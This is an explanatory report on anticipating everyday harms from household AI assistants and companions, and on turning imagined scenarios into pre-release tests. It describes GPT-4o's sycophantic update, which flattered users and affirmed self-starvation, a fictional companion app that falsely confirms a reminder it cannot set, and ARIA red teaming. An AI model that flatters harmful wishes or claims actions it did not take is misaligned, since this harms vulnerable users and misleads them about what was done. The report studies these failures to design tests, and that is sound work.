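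The writer's background may matter too. Some harm was described by 59 per cent of White participants and 44 per cent of the others, which surprised the researchers because AI systems have often discriminated against people of colour. They call the result exploratory because 106 people is a small sample for a statistical model with nine variables. The larger problem is that some people never had the chance to write. The participants were fluent English speakers with an average age of 37, and more than half had a degree. The researchers acknowledge that an online panel cannot reach people with low digital skills, so a 78-year-old like Derek is more likely to be a character in such a study than a participant.

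The same team has since turned the exercise into a general method. In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) propose adding it to the risk assessments that regulators already endorse. They want companies and policymakers to go beyond checklists and accept responsibility for impacts that nobody has yet documented. The 2024 paper describes how people of varied backgrounds learn about a technology and then each write a story alone. The organisers can then ask them to suggest remedies or judge whether an existing policy would help. With enough stories, analysts can count the impacts and compare what different groups foresee.

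The accompanying *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* says the method aims to imagine possible outcomes, not to predict them accurately. It can therefore help identify more possible harms, but it does not estimate how likely each one is. It also does not produce the kind of standard metric that industry and standards bodies prefer. In 2024, Kieslich and colleagues doubted that companies would adopt the method out of good will and argued that policymakers should make such methods compulsory.

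### Simulated participants and real ones

A language model can produce a long list of possible harms much faster than a human panel can. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, compared such lists with people's for four products at different stages of development. The products were a chatbot companion already in use, a soft toy in beta release that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" (which imitates a dead relative) in small trials, and a concept for an app that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers.

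The researchers ran the Futures Wheel with six simulated participants, or agents. Each was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with an assigned attitude to AI that ranged from alarmed to enthusiastic. The agents worked separately through three rings of consequences, the outermost for systemic ones. Without the assigned attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the consequences in that ring had been risks. The software then separated risks from benefits and removed duplicates. The researchers repeated this process 30 times for each product and found few new risks after about 20 runs.

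For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each filled in an on-screen wheel alone. Of these 84 people, 36 could ask an AI system for suggestions. Another 290 experts rated the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Of these raters, 170 rated risks from the agents and 120 rated risks from people. Seven "domain leaders" with backgrounds relevant to the three less mature products also rated risks and gave interviews of 45 to 90 minutes.

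| Source of the risks | Unique risks per product | Share judged systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 27 to 47 | 93% by experts, about 75% by leaders |
| People without AI | 7 to 17 from experts, 14 to 20 from laypeople | 12% to 43%, except one list at 100% |
| People with AI | 23 to 32 from experts, 13 to 23 from laypeople | 43% to 63% |

The raters saw a representative selection of the agents' risks (103 in some parts of the paper, 110 in others). Without AI, the laypeople listed at least as many risks as the experts. The suggestions helped the experts much more than the laypeople.

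The agents' lead on systemic risks is less impressive than it looks, because their prompt defined a systemic consequence, asked for several, and told them to state each as a present certainty. One of the resulting risks for the chatbot companion begins "Trust in mental health systems collapses nationally". A rater given a definition of systemic risk would find it hard not to call that systemic, whether or not a chatbot could cause it.

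The leaders made much the same complaint. One dismissed data breaches because they happen with any AI. Another asked whether griefbots could really cause "a collapse of social cohesion", and a third thought that "changes in family values" could mean almost anything. A product team could do little with such entries. The leaders did find the agents' lists broad, and one reported never having thought of some of the listed risks in that way.

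The human lists included no political or economic risks. The people wrote mostly about social harms, which made up 86 per cent of their risks for the chatbot companion and 89 per cent for the griefbot. For the assisted-dying app, 45 per cent of the risks they listed were legal. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that people notice a systemic threat when it affects them personally.

The way the team sorted the risks may partly explain this. A language model put each risk under only one heading, and at least one layperson had written that people could lose their jobs, a risk many readers would call economic. The writers in *My Future with My Chatbot* also raised unemployment and the power of large technology companies without any help. Laypeople can evidently think of economic harms, but whether they do may depend on the product and the question. The agents missed a category too, as they produced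 no environmental risks.

The leaders added 19 risks that the agents had missed, six each for the toy and the griefbot and seven for the assisted-dying app. Many drew on the leaders' knowledge of how institutions and families work. One leader asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. Leaders also expected children to grieve when a company discontinued a toy, and pointed out that discarded toys become electronic waste. One leader thought the griefbot might take over practical tasks after a death, such as arranging the funeral, which families and religious communities have usually handled. For the app, leaders worried about a grey market in drugs, and about women with little access to healthcare being steered towards assisted dying.

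The child's disclosure is the most useful of these for a design team. It specifies a user, an event and a gap in responsibility, so someone could write it up as a mundane scenario in an afternoon. The agents' list for the same toy includes "Social skill deficits become widespread among children", which gives a writer no specific user or event to start from.

The experts' ratings of likelihood are opinions that nobody checked against outcomes. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the agents' risks averaged between 3.57 for the griefbot and 3.84 for the toy. The griefbot's list included the collapse of the legal and moral frameworks that govern personal identity. Experts judged the humans' risks more likely and more severe, but a different panel gave those ratings, and a familiar harm may seem likelier because it comes to mind more easily. The ratings are also not probabilities,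 so they can't be scored against what later happens. The app had no outcomes to check because it did not exist. The chatbot companion is already in wide use, so a follow-up could at least count how many of the listed harms have occurred. Until someone does that, a longer list shows only that its source can produce more text about risk, not that it covers more of the harms that occur.

### How far participants usually take part

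Asking people to write whole scenarios is still fairly unusual in computing research. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. Only ten (17 per cent) did so mainly to anticipate threats and risks, and four of those, all from 2024, were about AI. The review places *My Future with My Chatbot* in the largest group, 22 papers that gathered people's needs and values. One of the risk papers quotes a practitioner who asked, "Why the heck didn't we think like this before?" The practitioner's clients hated how abstract AI ethics tools were.

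The reviewers also graded how much power participants had.

| Level | What participants do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank or comment on scenarios, or choose between them | 21 |
| Include | Change scenarios that researchers began | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the work as equals and control the outcome | 5 |

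In the remaining three papers, the researchers wrote and evaluated everything themselves. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers at the lowest level, while non-experts alone wrote them in all five at the highest. Only two papers in the review used scenarios written by language models. Barnett and colleagues searched a single digital library and did not use "design fiction" as a search term, so the review probably misses work in the tradition of Bleecker and Foster.

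In 19 of the 59 papers, researchers wrote the scenarios after watching or listening to the people concerned. This suits people with little time, but *Co-Creating the Future with AI* describes the writing as a black box for participants, who supply ideas and later receive finished scenarios. A carer might tell a researcher about her Thursday calls and find them in the final text as "increased burden on carers". Participants need to see the draft and be able to restore such details.

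People who cannot write can also create scenarios. One team made storyboards for people who cannot read, and another used recorded speech with blind participants. Members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities with researchers and discussed what green energy technology they would want there.

### A recommended mix

None of these studies tested which combination of authors foresees the most harm, so a recommendation has to rest on what each group has missed. For a product like Derek's assistant, the first authors should be five or six people already harmed by something similar, such as patients who missed medicine after a delivery service changed it. They know which supposedly future failures are already happening. A team should find them in person, through a charity or a pharmacy, because online panels leave many of them out. It should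 also pay them and let them decide what the final version says. Kieslich and colleagues caution that some marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part, and that working with them depends on trust, so a team may need to start months before it wants results.

Ordinary users should form the largest group, because they are good at imagining changed habits and dependence, and because many useful ideas are rare. If one person in twenty would think of a particular harm, ten writers have a 40 per cent chance of including someone who does (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>), and sixty have a 95 per cent chance. At the rate paid for the chatbot stories, sixty writers would cost $585 in fees, though reading and coding their work would cost far more. The calculation holds only if the panel includes the kind of person who would think of the harm. For example, adding a thousand writers in their thirties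 may reveal little about life at 78.

The team should next recruit two or three practitioners, in this case a pharmacist, a practice nurse and perhaps a delivery driver. They know what happens to a returned box, so they can supply the causes that lay writers leave vague and reject consequences that the product could not produce. The seven leaders did both in their interviews. The team should look for people who handle the relevant cases every week and not rely on job titles, since the experts recruited online listed fewer risks than laypeople when they worked without AI.

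A language model is worth using to broaden the list of failures, especially to add political and economic effects that people may leave out. It is less clear when to use it. Several leaders said that a ready-made list helped them get started, but Fröhling and colleagues warn that suggestions can pull people towards familiar ideas, because a model mostly recombines what others have already anticipated. It is safer for people to write first and for the model to add to their work. Someone should then try to trace each of the model's entries back to an event in one household, and drop any that nobody can trace.

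The group should also include developers, because only they know details such as the fact that a returned item drops off the reorder list. They should explain these details before anyone writes a scenario, and correct technical mistakes afterwards. They should not choose which scenarios to keep, given the habits seen in the NeurIPS statements and the pressure of a release date. A developer who wants to remove a scenario should have to give a written reason to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

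## Turning a scenario into a test before release

Derek's story describes how a returned box of tablets could leave a man without medicine. It does not show whether a real assistant would cancel the order, or how often. Finding that out requires putting the assistant in the same situation many times and counting what happens. A pre-deployment test does this before general release, with a stated measure and a threshold for failing.

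### From Derek's story to a test

The team starts by finding the moment where the story goes wrong and rewriting it as an event an outsider could observe. "The assistant lets Derek down" is too vague. A better version is that a user returns a substituted medicine, and 24 hours later the medicine is not on order and nobody has received a message about it. Two people reading the same logs would agree on whether that had happened. The definition leaves out Derek's blood pressure because it depends on many things besides the software. The time limit comes from the story, in which he has six tablets left, so a warning on the first day would still be useful.

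The team also needs to define unnecessary alerts and count them in the test. Otherwise, an assistant that rang Karen about every returned biscuit would pass, even though she would soon stop answering.

Next, the team decides who or what plays Derek. A script is enough to begin with, because he only hands back a box. Only people in Karen's position can show whether she would understand a warning.

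The team should set the threshold before the first run, or a looming release date will tempt it to accept whatever result it gets. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) can help the team choose the level. It analysed 774 AI applications, 261 of them cases of harm, and compared the performance a task requires with what a model can realistically achieve. Moderate accuracy is good enough for a voicemail transcript, because the recipient can guess the rest, but not for a court record. By the same reasoning, the threshold should be higher for ordering tablets than for ordering biscuits.

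The team can put a number on this comparison by multiplying the failure rate by expected use. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200,000 households use the assistant and each returns one substituted medicine a year. A failure rate of one in 100 would leave 2,000 people a year without their medicine, and a rate of one in 10,000 would leave 20. If the pharmacist and the patients on the team think 20 is the most anyone could defend, the threshold is one in 10,000.

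The team then repeats the test, because software built on a language model can respond differently to the same input. The team also tests close variants, changing details that should make no difference. Derek might return an inhaler, send back one box out of two, or tell the kitchen speaker "I don't want that one". Karen might be on holiday with her notifications off.

Finally, someone must record the decision, the software version, the number of runs and failures, the threshold, who decided, and, if the product is released despite failing, the reason. The team repeats the process for each update, because a change to how the product handles groceries can also alter how it handles medicines. The records also show whether a scenario ever delayed or changed a release.

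### How much a clean result proves

If the team runs the test 300 times independently and sees no failures, it can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For a failure rate of *p*, the probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.01. A product that fails 1 per cent of the time would therefore still pass all 300 runs about one time in twenty. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this limit, which is roughly 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure.

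| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be zero, but 300 runs without a failure can't prove that. A single failure in those runs would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 per cent.

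Meeting the threshold for Derek's tablets takes 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible with a script but not with human participants. Alternatively, the team could change the product so that ordinary code prevents any return from cancelling a prescription. An engineer could then check the rule by reading the code, and the team would no longer have to estimate how often a language model would get it right.

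The rule of three also depends on the runs being independent and resembling real use. Running the same words 300 times tests one situation thoroughly but reveals little about the inhaler. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) shows how repetition can mislead. In this experiment, 38 language models took a graduate economics exam. When the models did not have to explain their answers, adding a red herring to the problems cut accuracy from 55 to 44 per cent. Yet the answers were as stable as before, scoring 0.87 against 0.86 on a scale where 1 means the same answer in all five rounds. Repeating the altered problems would therefore have produced consistent answers, many of them wrong.

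Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured repeats and variants together in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started from widely shared social media posts about elementary AI mistakes, which closely resemble the casual failures in mundane scenarios, and then wrote new prompts in families of four close variants.

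The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, and with repeated tries they succeeded at least once on every prompt family. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and closely related prompts, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

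Part of the drop occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with each question. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. Someone who asks it one question a day has a 40 per cent chance of a month of correct answers.

These figures are more useful for deciding which variants to try than for estimating how often household products fail. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam is harder for models than everyday use would be. It also uses single questions without outside tools, whereas Derek's assistant has to work with a shop, a pharmacy and a delivery service. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a test of an assistant that reads medicine labels through a camera needs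 more variants of the label than of the spoken request.

### Who plays the user

The ways of supplying a user differ in cost, realism and how much time they can cover. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | Low, even for thousands of runs | Fixed wording, and nobody reacts | One exchange or a short series |
| Simulated users | Low to moderate | Varied replies, all of them from software | Months within the story, minutes in reality |
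| Recruited people | Moderate to high | Real confusion, usually about a made-up problem | About an hour, or weeks if the team keeps paying |
| Staged settings | High | Real reactions to a room that researchers arranged | One visit |
| Limited release | Moderate for the company, but users bear the risk | Real homes and real needs | Weeks or months |

Simulated users cost little and can hold a conversation. Rahwan and colleagues accept that software agents may sometimes stand in for human participants, especially in studying large-scale social effects that no laboratory could reproduce. But the result depends on how the agents are told to behave. A talkative simulated Derek would ask why the box was white, and the fault would never appear. In a trial of chatbots giving medical advice, simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people would fare with the chatbots.

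Recruited testers word things and misunderstand them in ways that a script's author would not think of. *Reality Check* (2025) argues for field testing, in which ordinary people try a system in a controlled setting, and suggests doing it before release. Their questions are also less likely to appear in the model's training data, because nobody can anticipate what thousands of testers will type. But a recruit who pretends to need tablets loses nothing if the tablets don't arrive, and so may be less careful than a patient. The recruit may also be more careful, because a researcher is watching.

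A limited release tests the system in real use instead of a simulation, which exposes people to real harm. For Derek's assistant, the pharmacy would have to keep its old delivery system running in parallel until the trial ended, and participants would need to know that they were in a trial.

It makes sense to start with the cheapest methods. Scripts can measure how often the software drops an order. Tests with a few dozen people like Derek and Karen can then show whether anyone notices, and a limited release can follow once the known faults are fixed.

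### ARIA, an official scenario test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses scenarios in a testing programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) argues that an application can do its job well and still harm people. A benchmark measures a model's output, but not whether anyone saw the answer, believed it or acted on it.

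ARIA therefore tests each application at three levels. Model testing uses scripted prompts to check what the application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave, and in field testing, they use it normally. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

The pilot's three scenarios are as ordinary as Foster's, but each stands in for a more serious risk. A chatbot that has to discuss a television series without giving away the plot represents keeping private or dangerous information secret. A meal planner that has to respect dietary restrictions represents the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. A travel planner represents the risk of confident falsehoods, and red teamers could try to get it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

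NIST's pilot report (2025) gives example scores for three applications, each on a different task. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television chatbot | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The meal planner did worst with scripted prompts, and the television chatbot did worst with ordinary users. A team that used only one method could have passed either product. The scores are still too rough to rely on heavily, because the meal planner's script had only eight prompts and *Branching Out* (2025) warns that the pilot results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty.

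The pilot also shows how hard it is to agree on what counts as a failure. The conversation reviewers judged 741 times whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell the other 111 times (15 per cent). A narrowly defined event, such as a medicine missing from the order list after 24 hours, should leave fewer unclear cases.

After each task, field testers filled in a questionnaire that asked, for example, how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. The answers describe intentions and don't show what the testers later ate. Schwartz and colleagues planned to start with risks that are directly observable while people use a system, so the pilot provided little evidence about habit change or dependence.

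ARIA also leaves the release decision to others. Schwartz and colleagues explain that NIST does not define thresholds, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that the programme does not certify products. A company could still release an application that scored poorly.

NIST has recently worked mostly on methods that other organisations can adapt. On 18 September 2026, it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October, sets out four stages for designing a customised assessment. A newer NIST programme does test AI models, but it is starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Makers of household assistants can use NIST's procedure,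 but they have to choose their own pass mark.

### Experiments on products that do not exist yet

All these tests need at least a prototype. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon propose simulations that can start earlier. In their method, which they call "science fiction science", researchers assign participants to different versions of an imagined technology and compare the participants' behavior.

Derek's story could become such an experiment before anyone builds the assistant, for the cost of some cardboard and a tablet computer. Researchers would give older volunteers a mock delivery that included a white box of tablets. Half would see "item substituted" on a mock screen, and the other half would see "same medicine, new box". The researchers would compare the share of each group who hand the box back. If the first group returned it much more often, the designers would have a reason to change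 the wording.

The three researchers give a more elaborate example in Nautilus' *How Science Fiction Can Save Us*. In Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", people raise digital pets and face losing them when the company behind them goes bankrupt. In the proposed experiment, a participant spends an hour teaching a similar creature and earns a $20 bonus. The researchers then announce that they will delete the creature. The participant can keep the full bonus and let it be deleted, give up half the money to save it, or sell it to another company for an extra $5. Changing the price of rescue to $2 or $18 would show how much people are willing to pay. Participants could answer the same question in a survey, but they would not have to give up any money.

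Rahwan and colleagues identify three threats to the validity of such experiments. Participants may not behave as future users will, since people are bad at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations. The real technology may differ from the simulated one. Surveys from about 20 years ago had this problem when they asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds. Society may also have changed by the time the product arrives, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

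More realistic staging mainly helps with the first of these problems. Researchers have used written descriptions, mock phone apps, virtual reality, robots that a person secretly controls and, at greater expense, habitats in which volunteers live as if on Mars. A vivid simulation can create its own problem, because participants may respond to the experimenters' vision of the future instead of the product. More realistic staging also does not improve the guess about the technology or the surrounding society.

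For that reason, Rahwan and colleagues suggest limiting the method to technologies that have reached at least level 4 on NASA's nine-level readiness scale, which means a small-scale prototype. The effects should be moderate and appear soon after people start using the product. An experiment could test whether parents would accept choosing an embryo's traits, but not what stigma might attach to the rejected traits over time. For AI, they recommend studying narrow applications, such as medical triage, over scenarios in which it transforms civilisation.

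Mundane scenarios mostly fit these limits, but some consequences identified with a Futures Wheel do not. Researchers can test in an afternoon whether people return a white box, but not whether the local chemist will cut its hours. Rahwan and his co-authors also worry that people will focus on a number and forget how uncertain it is. If 30 per cent of volunteers return the box, researchers can be more confident that the wording matters than that 30 per cent of customers will do the same.

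### Harms that take weeks or months

Habit change is hard to see in a short test because people keep their old habits for a while after they start using a product. In his first week with the assistant, Derek would probably still walk to the chemist. A tester who visited him then would see that he had two ways of getting his tablets and might conclude that the product had made him safer. He loses the safeguard only when he stops going, and the loss does no harm until the pharmacy changes a packet, which might happen once or twice a year.

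Dependence also develops slowly. If a person says she could manage without the product, the direct way to find out is to take it away for a while. Simulating a user does not shorten the wait for dependence to develop. Software can play through a year of Derek's orders in a few minutes, but it cannot give up a walk or lose a skill as he could.

A suitable trial would observe people before and after they received the product. It would also need a comparison group, since people of 78 may stop walking to the shops for other reasons. Suppose 100 households get the assistant and 100 similar ones do not. After three months, 35 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second no longer check the name on a medicine box. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. The trial would suggest a real change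 in habits but leave its size uncertain.

At the end, the researchers would switch the assistant off for a week, with a pharmacist ready to supply anything people missed, and count how many could reorder their own tablets. They would also have to follow up the people who dropped out. People who dislike a product tend to leave, so a satisfied group at the end may include only the people it suited.

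A trial of companion chatbots followed people for weeks to look for effects of this kind. Few companies will delay a product for a year to do the same, but they can run a limited release as a trial. Early users keep the product while researchers continue to measure its effects, and the company agrees beforehand which result would stop a wider release.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI had several kinds of test in place in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes flattery as well as replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

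OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The update did well on most of the checks before release. Automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the responses of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The warning came from what the company calls "vibe checks", in which employees spend time talking to each new model. Some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

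OpenAI then launched the new version despite a few people's unease, because the numbers were favourable and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

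Afterwards, OpenAI started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a version early.

A mundane scenario could probably have caught the fault if someone had turned it into a test, because the problem was visible in single replies. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts Bloomberg's report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". A writer who imagined a lonely student asking for encouragement late at night could have come up with a similar request. The team could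 have run that request, with variants, on the old and new versions and counted the replies that praised going hungry. If the new version had done so in just 5 per cent of cases, 300 runs would have produced about 15 examples. A fault that users notice within days is much easier to find than one that takes 30,000 runs to detect.

However, OpenAI lacked tests more than it lacked imagination. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but it had no release test for either. A scenario without a measure and a threshold would have been another subjective objection, and the company had already overruled those. Scenarios from ordinary users might have helped more by showing how people used the product. OpenAI admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more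 than they had a year earlier.

This verdict also benefits from hindsight. Before the release, a team would have had to choose a story about flattery from among hundreds of others for the test suite, and nobody can know whether it would have done so. Even the right story would have covered only part of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Counting bad replies would not have revealed whether a month of flattery made people less likely to ask a friend.

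## Assistants and companions in the home

People use AI at home as an assistant, to set reminders or control the heating, and as a companion to talk to. Derek's story was about an assistant. A companion is harder to test because it can change a person's habits or make them dependent even if it answers every message well. Using AI for companionship is already common. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily, mostly with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

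### Neil and Hattie

Neil is 43, divorced and living alone. He has a companion app called Hattie, which remembers past conversations. The other person in the story is his friend Graham, who runs a pub quiz team.

> Neil put a companion app called Hattie on his phone in the spring, when they sold the house, and he generally talked to it while he cooked. In October he told it that he and the rest of Graham's quiz team had come last. *Nobody knows the capital of Burkina Faso,* it wrote. On the Monday he asked it to remind him that the quiz had moved to Wednesday. *Done! I'll give you a nudge at six.* No reminder came, and at nine on Wednesday Graham sent a photograph of an empty stool. Neil blamed work, which was quicker than explaining, and used the same excuse the next week because Graham had accepted it. By Christmas Graham was inviting him only about once a month. Neil ate at seven and talked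 to Hattie until ten, and he was sleeping better than he had all year. In February a banner said that Hattie was *getting an upgrade* on the first of March. Afterwards it still had its record of the house and the stool, but when he said he'd had a rotten day, it gave him four ways to unwind, with headings. It used to ask whose tyres needed letting down. He told it to be more like before, and it thanked him for the feedback. For most of a fortnight he lay in bed rereading their January conversations on his phone, and he was late for work three times. Then he texted Graham, who said of course he should come. The team now had a woman called Sheila who was good on capitals, and teams were limited to four, so Neil sat at the end and kept the score.

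The casual failure is the missing reminder. The app has no reminder function, but its language model generates an agreeable confirmation anyway. Neil's habits change when he stops going out on quiz night, partly because of that failure and partly because his evenings at home are pleasant. His dependence shows in March, when he loses sleep over the update and is late for work. The table gives a test for each harm, with thresholds that a team could start from.

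| Harm | Test | The product fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Casual failure | Ask the app 3,000 times, in varied wording, for things it cannot do, such as alarms and bookings | Any reply claims that it has done them |
| Habit change | Give the app to half of a group of volunteers for 12 weeks and count everyone's face-to-face meetings | Those with the app average at least half a meeting a week fewer than the others |
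| Dependence | Then switch the app off for a week for half of its users, and ask all of its users each evening whether low mood cost them sleep, a meal or work | The share who say yes on three or more evenings is over 2 percentage points higher among those without it |

### Casual failures and their causes

Google's smartwatch software gave false confirmations like the one Neil got. Even after 3,000 runs without a false confirmation, up to 1,000 in every million such requests could still get one. As with Derek's tablets, a rule in ordinary code would be safer. The app could show a confirmation only when a reminder exists in the phone's calendar.

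Some household failures begin in remote services that home devices depend on. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud computing business left many Alexa speakers and Ring cameras unresponsive. Amazon traced the outage to a timing fault between automated programs that maintain internet address records. The fault left the entry for an important database blank. Laboratory tests of a speaker would not have found that fault, but a tester could cut the speaker's internet connection and list what a household can no longer do, such as turn off a lamp that has no other switch.

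A companion's manner can also change for technical reasons. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service might switch models mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI intended the software to work this way, but someone who had just confided something painful could find the tone changing at that moment, with no way to tell why.

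Assessors also have to weigh an assistant's failure rate against what it makes possible. A woman who cannot reach a light switch may benefit greatly from a speaker that gets nine requests in ten right, if she would otherwise have to ask someone every time. She also has more to lose from a false confirmation, because she may be unable to get up and check. A team that tests only with people who could manage without the product will underestimate both the benefit and the harm.

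### Relief from loneliness

Neil sleeps better while he has Hattie, and there is evidence for that part of the story too. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describes the evidence that companions relieve loneliness as emerging. According to the review, dependency-like use and the displacement of human contact have been documented in some groups, but nobody has yet measured how much of either companions cause across a whole population.

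How well a chatbot seems to relieve loneliness depends on what it is compared with. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-year university students, in which a chatbot eased loneliness less than another student did. Neil has no one to talk to in his kitchen at half past ten, so in his case it may be fairer to compare the chatbot with no conversation at all.

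Conversation may not be what reduces loneliness either. *Digital bridges to social connection* pooled four studies of robots. Two tested robotic pets, a cat and a seal, with older people in long-term care and found a reduction in loneliness, though its size was very uncertain. The two on conversational robots showed no clear effect. Four studies are too few to settle the matter, but a care home choosing between the two types has slightly more evidence for robotic pets.

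### Whether chatbots replace people

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

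In the revised results of October 2025, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in, but this is only a correlation because participants decided how much to chat. Heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonelier participants may have chatted more. The trial compared voices and topics, but it had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

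In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The companion had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends, but this perception was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that, four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

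That result counts against the idea that companions are addictive by nature, but a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect. A simple comparison needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary). With about 90 people in each group, *d* is 0.42, so the trial would probably have missed anything much smaller.

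*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, which assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General well-being and emotional state did not change significantly.

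These effects are small, and the participants knew they were going without AI, which may have prompted some to look for company or to report that they had. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent) than the 14-day group (14 per cent), although correcting for this gave similar results. The researchers enrolled only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users probably never entered the trial.

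Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84 per cent of these people, and most did not use it as a companion. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. Neil's story leaves out the possibility that a chatbot replaces small exchanges like these. A writer who imagines a lonely man confiding in a chatbot may overlook a sociable man who no longer rings his sister to ask how long to roast a chicken. The sociable man would make a better mundane scenario, because neither he nor his sister would think anything had gone wrong.

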